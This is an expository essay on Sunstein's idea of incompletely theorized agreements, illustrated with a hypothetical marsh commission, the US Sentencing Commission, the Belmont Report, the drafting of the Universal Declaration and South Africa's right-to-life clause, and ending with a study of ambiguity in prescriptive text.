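# Incompletely Theorized Agreements: Consensus on Cases Without Consensus on Principles

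## What it means to agree on a case but not on a theory

An incompletely theorized agreement is an agreement at one level of abstraction among people who disagree, or are undecided, at another. Two judges who never settle whether individual rights or general welfare come first may still agree that a tenant should win a case, on a ground narrow enough for both to accept. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the idea in 1994 to explain how courts decide cases in a society whose members disagree about liberty, equality and property. He suggested that such agreements might also serve workplaces, families and democratic politics.

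One of the first illustrations comes from *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994), which points out that people can want to protect endangered species for quite different reasons. Some think that humans have obligations to species or to nature as such, others care about ecological stability, and others hope that an obscure species will turn out to contain a medicine.

Suppose a commission of three must decide whether a developer may drain a marsh where a rare plant grows. All three members vote to protect the plant, but for different reasons. The preservationist would protect every natural species. The ecologist would protect whatever keeps an ecosystem stable, and this plant's roots hold the marsh together. The pharmacologist would protect possible sources of medicine, and close relatives of the plant have yielded drugs.

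Nobody here has traded a vote or settled for second best. Each commissioner thinks the outcome is right, which separates the case from an ordinary compromise. (Real courts and commissions do bargain, among other things over how broad a theory should accompany a result. Sunstein mentions this and sets it aside.)

### Verdict, rationale, low-level principle, theory

A verdict is the judgment on one case, such as who wins the lawsuit, which label applies to an item, or whether the marsh plant gets protection. A rationale is the reason a person gives for a verdict, or acts on. A theory is a highly abstract account from which someone might derive rationales. Examples are utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and Kantianism, which grounds morality in the respect that people owe each other as rational agents.

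People can share a theory without sharing a rationale, or the reverse. On the commission, the ecologist and the pharmacologist could both be utilitarians who differ only about what marsh plants do for people. Two preservationists could agree word for word that every natural species deserves protection, one because God made it and the other because living things have value in themselves. Sunstein's own usage is looser. He uses "theories" and "abstractions" interchangeably in the lectures and counts the three grounds for protecting species as theories.

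A low-level principle is a narrow reason that explains a verdict and is compatible with several theories. Suppose the commissioners publish this sentence with their decision: "The commission refuses permission to destroy the only known population of a native plant when the developer has another site." The preservationist can readily sign it, the ecologist can sign it because native plants often serve ecological functions that nobody notices until the plants are gone, and the pharmacologist can sign it because nobody can test a plant that no longer exists. The sentence gives the developer a reason for the refusal without explaining why plants matter.

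Sunstein describes low-level principles as justifications that nobody presents as deriving from a large theory and whose relation to the large theories is ambiguous. In the 1994 lectures, they are compatible with "one or more" such theories. Sunstein changed this to more than one in the essay that followed, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). The later wording is better because a principle that only a utilitarian could accept would not help people with different theories agree.

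Participants in law who agree on a case may have no high-level theory, or may find theoretical disputes irrelevant, confusing or annoying. Sunstein compares them to someone who knows that bee bites sting and that snow melts without knowing exactly why. A person can likewise know that slavery is wrong, or that everyone should have just one vote, without having worked out why. So people who seem to disagree about theory are often just uncertain about it, and a single person's judgment can also be incompletely theorized.

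### High and low are relative

"Low-level", "high" and "abstract" are comparative terms, like "big" and "old". Sunstein shows this with a series of claims about free speech, ordered from concrete to abstract. The first is that members of the Nazi Party may march in Skokie, Illinois, a suburb where many Holocaust survivors lived when a Nazi group sought to march there in 1977. Next is the "clear and present danger" test, which lets government restrict speech only when the speech threatens serious and imminent harm. Then comes the constitutional phrase "freedom of speech", followed by personal autonomy, one of the grounds people offer for having free speech. The danger test is abstract compared with the claim about Skokie but quite concrete compared with the constitutional phrase, which is itself concrete compared with autonomy.

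Legal writers also call abstract theory "deep," where Sunstein calls it "high." Legal Theory Lexicon's *Overlapping Consensus & Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (2004), an online guide for law students, puts particular questions at the surface of a pool and theory at the bottom. Its example is the mailbox rule in contract law, under which an acceptance takes effect when the sender posts it. A dispute about the exact scope of that rule leads down to the nature of offer and acceptance, then to the basis of contractual obligation, and finally to the nature of moral obligation.

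The levels are relative, so a principle's wording alone doesn't show whether it is low-level. Two judges may accept the danger test but justify it differently, one by appeal to autonomy and the other by appeal to democracy. For them, the test is a low-level principle on which they agree. Judges who disagree about the test itself will have to find agreement at a lower level, perhaps on the facts of the march. Sunstein concedes that no algorithm distinguishes a high-level theory from an intermediate one.

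Sunstein defines completely theorizing a subject as accepting both a general theory and the steps that connect it to a concrete conclusion. He thinks people rarely do this, which would make almost every agreement incompletely theorized. I think the label alone therefore conveys little information. It becomes more informative when the speaker specifies the level at which people agree and the level at which they disagree.

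### Where the gap can fall

Sunstein does add this, and distinguishes three kinds of agreement by where the gap falls.

| Kind of agreement | What people share | What stays open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a general principle | The principle | What it requires in particular cases | Murder is wrong, but is abortion murder? |
| On a mid-level principle | The principle | Both its foundation and its applications | Government may not discriminate by race |
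| On an outcome | The verdict and a low-level reason for it | The theory behind the reason | The law should protect endangered species |

An agreement on a general principle is incompletely theorized because it is incompletely specified. People accept the words but have not agreed on what follows from them. Such agreements are common in constitutions and regulatory statutes, where someone else has to supply the content later.

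People can agree on a mid-level principle while disagreeing about both the theory behind it and how it applies to particular cases. Those who all reject racial discrimination by government may have no common theory of equality, and they may disagree about affirmative action or about whether a prison may segregate inmates when racial tension is severe. Similarly, lawyers may accept the danger test while disagreeing about whether its basis is utilitarian or Kantian and whether it permits government to regulate a particular speech by members of the Ku Klux Klan.

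Sunstein is most interested in agreement on outcomes, because judges have to decide cases whether or not they have a theory. The commission's decision is an example, provided that the commissioners really accept the sentence they signed. Much labor law is another. People may agree that the law should protect unions from certain kinds of employer coercion, but for different reasons, such as the democratic character of unions, industrial peace or basic rights.

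This division into three is mainly a convenience. Thirteen years later, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguished two kinds: agreements on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech, which help people make a constitution, and agreements on particular doctrines and practices, which help them live under one.

One of the 1994 examples also fits the scheme badly. Sunstein writes that judges may agree that the Supreme Court should not overrule *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognized a constitutional right to abortion. (The Court overruled it in 2022.) One judge would keep the decision out of respect for precedent, another because it protects women's equality, another because it protects privacy, and another because restrictions on abortion are unlikely to protect fetuses in practice. These judges agree on the outcome, but it is not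 clear that they share even a low-level reason for it, though the definition of an outcome agreement seems to require one.

If the commissioners each wrote a separate opinion about the marsh, they would be in that position. If they announced only "permit refused", they would reach the limiting case, full particularity, in which people agree on a verdict without agreeing on or stating any reason for it. A jury's verdict is the familiar example. When twelve jurors say "guilty", the court does not ask whether the fingerprint or the confession persuaded them, or whether the same evidence persuaded them all. Judges usually work differently because, as Sunstein notes, people in law almost always offer reasons of some kind.

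How much a stated reason commits people to depends on its depth and width. Depth is how far the makers of a decision explain its foundations, and width is how many other cases they fit it to. A 60 mph speed limit is wide because it applies to every driver on the road, and shallow because people can agree that it makes sense, and that defendant Jones broke it, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. The commission's decision would be deep and narrow if it published forty pages on the intrinsic value of living things but confined the ruling to this one marsh. Sunstein refers to both dimensions when he says that ambitious thinkers want their decisions to cohere "horizontally" with other cases and "vertically" with deeper principles, and that they will probably have to disregard many decided cases to achieve this.

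### Agreeing on the list, agreeing on the test

When people say they agree about the law, they may mean several things. Tutt (2015) argues in *Legal Agreement* that nobody can speak intelligibly about whether people agree without first choosing a kind of agreement. The two kinds that matter most here are extensional and intensional agreement. People agree extensionally about a term when they apply it to the same cases, and intensionally when they hold the same view of what makes it apply.

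A stock example from philosophy shows how people can agree on cases without agreeing on a theory. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to roughly the same animals. Two people could go through a zoo, each using one of these phrases, and produce identical lists while checking for different organs.

People can also agree on a principle but disagree about a case. Two ecologists may agree that a plant deserves protection when it keeps an ecosystem stable, and still vote differently on the marsh because they disagree about a factual question, whether the sedges would hold the bank just as well.

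Tutt uses such distinctions against an argument in legal philosophy. Legal positivists hold, roughly, that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what officials accept, and not on whether the law is just. They often appeal to the "massive agreement" that supposedly exists about what the law is. Tutt thinks we should be suspicious of this appeal because it relies on a generalized notion of agreement. That seems right to me, at least for easy cases. Even if thousands of lawyers would all say that Jones broke the speed limit, that doesn't show that they agree about what makes something law.

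The same caution applies to the commission. After their first vote, its three members might well have said they agreed on which living things are worth protecting, but later cases could divide them. Suppose the next case is a snail that no other species depends on, and that chemists have tested and found nothing of use in. The preservationist votes to protect it, and the ecologist and the pharmacologist see no reason to. After that comes a reed that a nursery bred by crossing two others, and which now holds a riverbank in place. The ecologist wants to save it, but the preservationist does not count it as a natural species, and the pharmacologist has no interest in reeds.

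They shared a verdict. To share a concept, they would also need a common way of sorting cases, one that would lead them to classify new cases alike as well as those they had already judged. We cannot tell from one unanimous vote whether they share a concept, or even from a hundred, if all hundred cases resemble the marsh plant in being natural, ecologically useful and medically promising at once.

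A shared concept still requires much less than a shared theory. Most people distinguish chairs from stools in much the same way, even when they haven't seen the particular chair before, but few could give a definition that holds up under questioning. Concepts can also overlap in part, and how far people agree then depends on how broad a principle they share. If the commissioners sincerely accept the sentence they published about the only known population of a native plant, they will continue to agree about other plants that fit the description, even if they disagree about snails.

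### Mill, Sunstein and Rawls

The idea that people agree more easily below the level of ultimate principle is much older than the term. Sunstein's first lecture opens with a passage from John Stuart Mill's essay on Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. Mill, also a utilitarian, thought happiness was too complex and indefinite to pursue directly, so people have to pursue it through secondary ends. People with different ultimate standards often agree on these ends, and Mill wrote that they are "more easily brought to agree in their intermediate principles" than in their first ones. Mill was still writing about principles, whereas Sunstein extends the idea to judgments about who wins a particular case.

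Sunstein gave the lectures at Harvard between November 29 and December 1, 1994, as part of the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, and the *Harvard Law Review* published the essay version in 1995. The main, descriptive claim was that incompletely theorized agreements are everywhere in Anglo-American law and that people rarely notice them. If so, this is a problem for scholars who interpret whole areas of law through one general theory, as Sunstein says Richard Posner and Ronald Dworkin do. Sunstein also argued that courts do well to decide cases this way, and most of the later dispute is about that claim.

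Readers in 1994 already knew a similar idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. In a free society, people will hold many different comprehensive doctrines, meaning whole outlooks on religion, morality and the good life. Rawls (1989), in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, argued that a constitutional regime can still keep widespread allegiance because people with different doctrines may agree on one political conception of justice, which he called an overlapping consensus. In Legal Theory Lexicon's example, a Catholic might support the conception for reasons from the natural law tradition, and a secular humanist might support much the same conception for other reasons. The 1989 article is partly an answer to readers who had worried that this made political philosophy "political" in the wrong way. Rawls meant that the Catholic and the humanist each endorse the conception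 on their own moral grounds, not as a truce between interest groups.

The *Lexicon* treats Rawls's idea and Sunstein's as expressions of one intuition, that people who cannot agree on deep questions should look for agreement on shallower ones. Sunstein distinguishes the two more sharply in a footnote in the lectures. He grants that both aim at stability among people with different comprehensive views, but his interest is in people who disagree on general principles and agree on individual cases. He thinks Rawls cares more about "the opposite possibility", in which people agree on an abstraction but judge particular cases differently. The Legal Theory Lexicon entry more mildly calls Sunstein's idea "related but different".

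The milder phrase is fairer to Rawls. A political conception of justice is less abstract than Catholicism or secular humanism, so Rawls's citizens also agree on something less abstract than what they disagree about. By the general definition, theirs is an incompletely theorized agreement. "Opposite" makes sense only when the conception of justice is compared with court cases, because Rawls's agreement is then the abstract one and Sunstein's the more concrete.

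The two agreements also serve different purposes. Rawls wants one that covers the constitutional essentials and lasts for generations, which requires people to agree on a worked-out conception of justice. The commissioners need to agree on much less, because they only have to decide what to do about a marsh. Rawls's Catholic and humanist agree that the constitution should guarantee free speech, but they still have to decide about Skokie, and their consensus doesn't ensure that they will reach the same decision.

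## How people with different theories reach the same verdict

People with different theories reach the same verdict by several routes. The marsh commissioners' vote is an example of one, in which three different premises all happened to support protecting the plant. The route matters because it affects how likely the agreement is to hold in the next case.

Like the commissioners' premises, theories of criminal punishment often overlap. Courts give a robber who shoots the teller a longer sentence than one who passes a note across the counter. A person who thinks punishment should match what the offender deserves will approve, since shooting someone is worse. A person who thinks punishment exists to deter will also approve, since a robber who faces the same sentence either way has less reason not to shoot. The two may disagree about tax evasion. Evaders are hard to catch, so deterring them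 may require a heavier sentence than the offense deserves.

Sometimes nobody in the group is applying a theory. A visitor who sees a nurse slap a confused patient knows at once that this is wrong, and so does the visitor at the next bed, though neither could say much about why. (Whether people can report the reasons they really act on is a separate question, and an experimental one.)

Groups also get stuck on an abstract question and look for an easier one. Suppose the marsh commissioners spend a morning debating whether plants matter in themselves. The chair then asks whether the developer has another site. He does, and they quickly agree on a verdict. They still haven't settled whether plants matter in themselves, and they would have had to return to that debate if there had been no other site.

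A settled rule can let people with different theories reach the same verdict with little discussion. Suppose one judge thinks contracts bind because promises do, and another thinks they bind because commerce depends on predictability. Both hold that an acceptance mailed on Tuesday took effect that day, because the mailbox rule makes an acceptance effective when it is sent. Either might have chosen a different rule if free to do so, but neither thinks the rule should be reconsidered in this case.

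Some people have a theory but keep it to themselves. Suppose a judge who believes in a broad constitutional right of privacy needs the vote of a colleague who doesn't, so she writes only that the search warrant had the wrong address on it. Her opinion reads like that of a judge with no theory of privacy, and a later reader can't tell from the text alone whether she had one.

Real groups mix these routes, sometimes in a single meeting. The records left by two American commissions and the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights show how they did this.

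### The Sentencing Commission: start from what judges already do

In 1984 Congress created the United States Sentencing Commission to replace the discretion of individual federal judges with binding ranges of punishment. The top of a prison range could exceed the bottom by no more than 25 percent, so the commissioners had to produce specific numbers rather than generalities about justice.

One of them was Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice. He recalled in *Federal Sentencing Guidelines Revisited* (1998) that he had worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee while Congress considered the reform. His fullest account of the Commission's choices is a 1988 law review article that the U.S. Sentencing Commission (1992) reprinted.

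Some experts urged the Commission to follow "just deserts" by ranking crimes by seriousness and making the punishments follow the ranking. Breyer objected that the commissioners ranked crimes differently, and that a group in this position tends to trade. Commissioner A gets tough sentences for pollution, B for whatever conduct B finds repugnant, and C for something else, so punishments go up across the board. Sunstein opens the 1994 lectures with a later, blunter version of this objection, in which Breyer invites doubters to rank all the crimes themselves, ask their friends to do the same, and see whether the lists match.

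Other experts put deterrence first, and Breyer found some of their work useful. It suggested, for instance, that a medium sentence might deter nearly as well as a very long one, and that even a short prison term might deter white-collar offenders better than long probation. But nobody had data detailed enough for the Commission to fill in a sentencing table. No study showed whether 30 months would prevent more robberies than 27.

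The Commission therefore analyzed about 10,000 cases and mostly set its sentences near the average that judges had been imposing. Advocates of desert and of deterrence could both accept this, partly because past judges had included people of both views. The commissioners also relied on the overlap between the two theories, observing in a statement of principles they adopted in December 1986 that desert and crime control usually, but not always, dictate similar punishments.

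Where they departed from the averages, they went back to ordinary bargaining and argued at length over which facts about an offender should count. Some wanted past arrests to weigh against a defendant, and others wanted age, employment and family ties to weigh in the defendant's favor. They eventually drew on what the Parole Commission had already done to write these rules, again borrowing a settled answer.

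Paul Robinson, the only commissioner to dissent, thought the method was a mistake from the start. In *Dissenting View of Commissioner Paul H. Robinson* (1987), he imagines a young addict who sells drugs to acquaintances to pay for his own habit. One judge imposes a long prison term to deter other sellers. Another imposes a very short one, followed by supervised treatment, to cure the addiction. Each sentence makes sense given its aim, but the average of the two is too short to deter other sellers and provides no treatment.

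When two people support the same verdict for different reasons, each gets what they wanted. Any agreement that consists of a number has a serious problem, though, because if they accept the midpoint between different verdicts, they may get something that neither had a reason to want.

Robinson had a legal objection as well, since the statute told the Commission to find out the past averages and also said that it "shall not be bound" by them. And the averages did not really describe the past. About half of federal offenders had received sanctions other than prison, such as fines or probation, but the figures for time served covered only offenders who went to prison. (The research director told Robinson that the staff had sometimes adjusted for this. Robinson could not discover when or how.)

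Breyer and Robinson also disagreed about whether crimes could be ranked at all. Robinson complained that the Commission had never systematically considered existing research on how much harm crimes do and how serious the public thinks they are. That weakens the excuse that the commissioners couldn't agree, but doesn't eliminate it, because even if a survey supplied a ranking, they would still have had to agree to defer to it.

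An average may also preserve whatever was wrong with the decisions that went into it. *Sentencing Guidelines*, a chapter in a multi-volume work on criminal justice reform, cites a 1991 review of studies on racial discrimination at sentencing, whose lead author was William Wilkins, the Commission's chairman. Suppose judges had been giving one group of defendants 30 months and everyone else 20 for equally serious offenses. If that group made up 80 percent of the people convicted of offense A and 20 percent of those convicted of offense B, the average sentences would be 28 months for A and 22 for B. Guidelines that copied these averages would treat everyone convicted of A alike, whatever their race, but would punish A more heavily than B solely because of the earlier discrimination.

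The Commission could depart from past averages when enough members saw a reason to. For example, it deliberately raised sentences for many white-collar crimes, for which judges had often given plain probation. Robinson would have reversed the Commission's order of work by writing the guidelines from stated purposes first, then comparing them with past practice and closely examining any large difference. This would have exposed inherited biases, but it would also have required an agreement on purposes that, by Breyer's account, the commissioners didn't have.

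### The National Commission: did the cases come first?

In 1974 Congress set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research after reports of abuses. In one of them, the Tuskegee study, government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Over about four years, the commission's eleven members made recommendations on research with fetuses, children, prisoners and people in mental institutions.

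The bioethicist Albert Jonsen was one of the Commission's eleven members, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on its staff. The experience led them to write *The Abuse of Casuistry* (Jonsen and Toulmin 1988), which defends casuistry, the method of starting from cases whose answer is settled and comparing them with cases whose answer is not. On their account, moral knowledge lies mainly in recognizing clear examples of cruelty, kindness or fairness, which even a small child can do. Their main evidence is the Commission. They report that its members largely agreed when they discussed particular kinds of research, but disagreed when they tried to explain why.

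Toulmin told the story again in 2004, in an oral history recorded by the US health department (HHS). He said that at the end of each round of discussion, perhaps two of the eleven would disagree with the rest. The majority agreed for quite different reasons: "the Protestants agreed for Protestant reasons, the Catholics agreed for Catholic reasons", and so on.

He describes a public hearing at which a young lawyer from New York denounced all research on young children. Afterwards, commissioners told each other that they must find some way of "decriminalizing Piaget", the Swiss psychologist who worked out how children think largely by watching them and asking them questions. They already agreed that Piaget's research was acceptable and were looking for a rule that would allow it.

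It seems odd to say that the eleven commissioners couldn't agree on the reasons for their recommendations, because they also signed a famous statement of principles. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *The Belmont Report* (1978) sets out three: respect for persons, which requires informed consent; beneficence, which requires weighing risks against benefits; and justice, which governs the selection of subjects. Descriptions of the Commission's work therefore usually start with principles and move to cases. The National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse*, for example, presents Belmont as the place where the Commission developed the general principles behind its recommendations.

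The dates give Jonsen and Toulmin some support. Toulmin recalled that the Commission spent its first four months mainly on fetuses. The report grew out of a meeting at the Belmont conference center in February 1976, and the final text came more than two years later. Jonsen told HHS that he had regarded the report as secondary to the recommendations, which he considered the real work, and as perhaps a little too abstract for its readers.

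Tom Beauchamp, the staff philosopher who drafted most of Belmont, remembers the relation differently. In an interview for the same HHS oral history, he said that Belmont's one purpose was to explain the framework principles that the Commission "operated on" in its other volumes. On this view, the Commission was already using the principles and he wrote them down. But he also said that he kept going back to the finished reports to make sure that nothing in Belmont contradicted them, as someone would if the conclusions were settled and the principles had to fit them. He estimated that all of the Commission's discussion of Belmont in session took up less than 100 pages of transcript.

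That last figure is hard to reconcile with Beauchamp's claim ten years earlier, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), that the Commission struggled with principles from 1974 to 1978 because Congress had instructed it to identify them. Perhaps the members struggled with principles mostly while discussing something else. But none of these memories deserves too much weight. In his interview, Toulmin wrongly describes Tuskegee as a series of injections of cancerous material. Jonsen remembers the last editing session taking place at his home in San Francisco, while Beauchamp places it in a meeting room at the National Institutes of Health. All three men also had a stake in the answer. Jonsen and Toulmin went on to champion casuistry, and Beauchamp co-wrote the standard textbook of ethics by principles with James Childress.

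Jonsen's account of research on children is stronger evidence than a general recollection, because it goes partly against his own method. The Commission nearly reached a dead end over experiments that offer the child no direct benefit and carry more than minimal risk, but might stop an epidemic such as polio. Jonsen says it had no answer because approval appeared to go against "all of our principles". So the principles did constrain the members, and a shared perception of the case did not settle the question. They then decided that someone would have to wait for an actual emergency and judge its urgency and risks in detail, which is what a casuist would advise.

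Beauchamp's 1994 article gives a more philosophical argument that principles must come first. No moral conclusion follows from the fact that one person will die without another's bone marrow, or from any number of further facts, until somebody adds a premise such as "people ought to donate marrow to save a life". Likewise, to say that a new case resembles a settled one in the ways that matter, a person needs some standard of what matters.

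This argument is logically hard to fault, but it doesn't show that the commissioners had the premise in mind when they judged. A speaker can notice that a sentence is ungrammatical without having the rule in mind. The argument also doesn't show that the commissioners shared one premise, since the Protestants and the Catholics could each have supplied their own.

Both camps can be mostly right about the history because "high" and "low" are relative. "Researchers must obtain informed consent" is abstract compared with a decision about one vaccine trial, but quite concrete compared with a theology of the person. The members seem to have agreed on most verdicts and on principles at this middle level, and to have worked the two out together, while disagreeing about the underlying theory. "Agreement without a shared theory" describes this better than "agreement on cases before principles," which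 oversimplifies the order.

### The Universal Declaration: a list without a foundation

Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, was an earlier and more famous advocate of the same idea. In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, sent a questionnaire on human rights to scholars and public figures. Gandhi replied that rights come from duties well performed. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought the whole theory of natural rights untenable. In his 1948 introduction to the published replies, Maritain described a meeting of one of UNESCO's national commissions where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. Those champions answered, "we agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why."

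Maritain thought that people who cannot agree about the nature of the world or of human beings can still agree on practical rules for living together. He thought this was the most anyone could hope for, and that it was enough for the purpose. He believed that rights rest on natural law and that this justification was the true one, but he didn't expect a Marxist to accept it as a condition of signing.

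The story is secondhand and describes a different meeting, though people often repeat it as if it were about the drafters of the Universal Declaration. The UN Commission on Human Rights, under Eleanor Roosevelt, drafted the Declaration, and historians differ on how much UNESCO's philosophers mattered to that work. Mary Ann Glendon, in *A World Made New* (2001), takes the replies to UNESCO's survey as evidence that a core of practical ideas about decent treatment is widespread, even though the drafters received UNESCO's report coolly and chose not to circulate it. Mark Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), reexamined the replies and found them more discordant, and more heavily Western, than UNESCO's summary had suggested. On either account, the survey did little to shape the text.

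John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer who ran the UN's human rights division, compiled the first draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights largely from existing national constitutions and proposals that various organizations had sent in. The Sentencing Commission took the same approach forty years later, starting from what was already in place when nobody could agree on a foundation.

The delegates argued about foundations when the wording forced them to. A draft of Article 1 said that human beings are endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. Brazil proposed adding that they are created in the image of God. Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, urged the others to leave such questions out so that everyone could accept the article. Brazil withdrew its proposal, and the delegates also struck "by nature". The final article says that human beings are endowed with reason and conscience,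 but not by what. Several of the people who agreed to this had firm views on the matter, including Charles Malik of Lebanon, a professional philosopher and one of the main drafters. They kept their theories out of the document because including them would have lost votes.

The delegates also agreed for a less calculated reason, their revulsion at what the Nazis had done. Johannes Morsink traces article after article to this revulsion in *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1999). The delegates did not need a theory of the person to know that those acts were wrong or to write prohibitions against them.

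The Declaration is still a different kind of agreement from a verdict on prison sentences or on research with children, because its drafters agreed on a list of principles before most of the cases had arisen. It commits its supporters to a right to life, for example, but doesn't settle whether a state may execute a murderer.

### Who was in the room, and what stayed off the agenda

In all three bodies, some of the agreement came from choices that somebody made before the discussion began.

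Membership is the plainest of these. *Society's Choices*, published by the National Academies (1995), notes that political as well as substantive considerations influenced the selection of the National Commission's members. The Commission's Protestants, Catholics and Jews differed in theology, but they were all people an official might consider suitable for a government commission on research. The New York lawyer who wanted no research on young children spoke at a hearing but had no vote. Toulmin also remembers protesters against brain surgery who broke into a meeting in San Francisco and forced it to disperse. Two or three members with views like theirs could have made nine-to-two votes much closer.

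The Declaration passed in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions from Saudi Arabia, South Africa, and the Soviet Union and its allies. Most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule and had no vote. A single delegate could influence the text. Hansa Mehta of India objected to "all men" in Article 1, and it became "all human beings".

The choice of cases had as much influence. Jonsen says that Belmont confined justice to the selection of research subjects because that was where the members had seen abuse, in studies that used prisoners, minorities and the sick poor. This is good evidence that cases shaped the principle, but it is also a reason for caution, because different scandals would have produced a different principle of justice. Most of the examples came from medicine, and Beauchamp concedes that the Commission paid very little attention to social science.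 Likewise, the Sentencing Commission's averages came from the offenders whom judges had sent to prison. John Arras's *Getting Down to Cases*, a critical study of Jonsen and Toulmin's casuistry, argues more generally that casuists have trouble identifying which cases are morally significant. Beauchamp adds that they have no clear safeguard against a biased run of cases, since they base each new verdict on earlier ones.

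Some questions were never decided. The Belmont Report does not mention conflicts of interest, although Toulmin recalls that members often discussed them between meetings. Jonsen calls the omission "a little bizarre", given that earlier writers had worried so much about doctors who experiment on their own patients. The Declaration has no article on the rights of minorities because delegates could not agree on one. On the day the General Assembly adopted the Declaration, it passed a separate resolution calling for further study of the question.

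## The opposite pattern: shared principles, disputed cases

South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 gave every person "the right to life". The negotiators who accepted those words disagreed about whether the state could continue to execute murderers, and they deliberately left that question to the future Constitutional Court. In 1995, in *S v Makwanyane*, the Court ruled that the death penalty for murder was unconstitutional.

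This was an incompletely specified agreement, the reverse of the marsh commissioners' vote: the negotiators agreed on the words and differed over a case. (The Court then did what the commissioners had done. All eleven judges reached the same result, and each wrote a separate opinion.)

Negotiators of these agreements tend to look for wording that every side can sign. When they disagree about how it applies to some cases, they leave those applications out to preserve the agreement. A court, an agency or an official, by design or by default, then has to decide questions on which the signers never agreed, usually without having taken part in the negotiations.

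Sunstein finds the pattern in everyday political arguments, such as the dispute over affirmative action. He also finds it among people who believe in liberty but disagree about whether the law may require employers to provide health care. After communism, several Eastern European countries adopted constitutions with many abstract provisions, and by 1994 their citizens were disputing what those provisions required.

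Legislatures do the same when they set up regulatory agencies. Members of Congress who could not agree on how strict a rule should be have agreed that it should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or leave "a margin of safety". The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, for instance, requires the government to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". That could mean as far as an industry can go and still survive, or only as far as the benefits justify the cost. Justice William Rehnquist complained in 1980 that the requirement was a mirage that took whatever form the viewer wanted. In 1981, eleven years after the Act passed, the Supreme Court consulted a dictionary, read "feasible" as "capable of being done", and concluded that Congress had not asked for a comparison of costs and benefits.

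### What the signers share

Two people who both accept "equality" but disagree about affirmative action may share an idea or only a word. Philosophers have offered several accounts of such disagreements, and these lead to different expectations about how the dispute will go.

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that arguing about the proper use of some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, is part of using them. Such a concept names something people value. It has several parts, which people can rank differently, and each side knows that others do. Gallie imagined a sport in which teams excel at different styles of play and each team's supporters regard it as the true champion. He thought the supporters were still talking about the same thing because they all looked back to the same original exemplar of good play.

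On Gallie's account, both sides of the affirmative action dispute will go on producing respectable arguments, and neither will win outright. This fairly describes the last fifty years. But it is hard to say what the common exemplar of equality is, and without one Gallie has no way to tell a contested concept from two concepts that share a name. His account also has trouble explaining why some disputes end. Hardly anyone now argues that racial equality is compatible with segregated schools, though many people once did.

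In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind, but his instruction isn't limited to them. If a child convinces him that something he had always thought fair is unfair, he will accept that his instruction covered it. He has given the children the concept of fairness and left them to find the best conception of it, that is, the best account of what fairness requires. Rawls had drawn a similar distinction for justice.

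For equality, the concept might be that government must treat its citizens as equals. One conception forbids officials to sort people by race at all, while another forbids laws that keep a racial group in an inferior position. Dworkin would expect these to be rival answers to one question. He would also expect one to be better, so a judge has to argue for it and can't stop at what the drafters had in mind. This helps with the awkward fact that the Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, also funded segregated schools in Washington.

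The concept has very little content. A segregationist could accept that government must treat citizens as equals, and the defenders of "separate but equal" said they did. If that is enough for sharing a concept, then knowing that people share one barely helps us predict how they will judge cases. Critics add that Dworkin's approach can bind people to a conception they would have rejected, on the ground that they accepted the concept.

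Henry Richardson's *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990) is more about what people do next. To specify a norm is to narrow it by adding clauses about who must act, when, how or why. The narrower norm counts as a specification only if the added clauses are relevant to the original and any act that satisfies the narrower norm would also satisfy the original. "Protect rare plants" might become "protect rare plants by refusing permits to developers who have another site". Nobody could deduce the second norm from the first, but someone who adopts it has done more than weigh up one case, because she must also follow it in the next. She should choose the specification that makes her norms as a whole most coherent.

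Richardson's account suggests that people can settle hard cases gradually by adding qualifications to a principle, and that those who disagree should be able to find the clause they disagree about. This works very well for a word like "feasible" but less well for affirmative action. "Treat the races equally by never considering race" and "treat the races equally by removing what past discrimination left behind" both narrow the same principle, and each fits the other beliefs of the people who favor it. Coherence can help one person decide what to think, but a group whose members start from different beliefs may end up with several coherent answers.

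### What leaving it open achieves

Leaving disputed cases open helps a text get adopted. South Africans voted in their first democratic election in 1994 without first settling whether to keep the death penalty. An open text can also adapt to new technologies and changing views of cruelty that its drafters didn't foresee. A court can apply the word "cruel" to punishments invented after the text was written.

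People often explain the first benefit by saying that each side can read its own meaning into vague words. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in public discussions. They scored a statement's ambiguity by asking a varied set of raters whether it would permit particular cases. If *x* is the share who say yes, the score for that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 1 when the raters split evenly, 0.36 when nine in ten agree, and 0 when they all do. The statement's score is the average over its cases.

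The researchers applied the ambiguity measure to four online discussions, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, in which participants had split into two camps. More ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support from both camps. In a British experiment where small groups rated statements meant to express their common ground, more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings, more lukewarm ones, and nearly the same amount of opposition.

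This is a problem for the idea that vagueness wins people over, with two reservations. First, the raters were language models, and their scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those of human raters on a test set of 20 campus speech policies. Second, people voting on a stranger's statement are in a different position from negotiators who need each other's signatures. The South African negotiators adopted "the right to life" because they could agree on nothing more exact, not because its vagueness appealed to them. Dong and colleagues leave the question of such elite bargains open.

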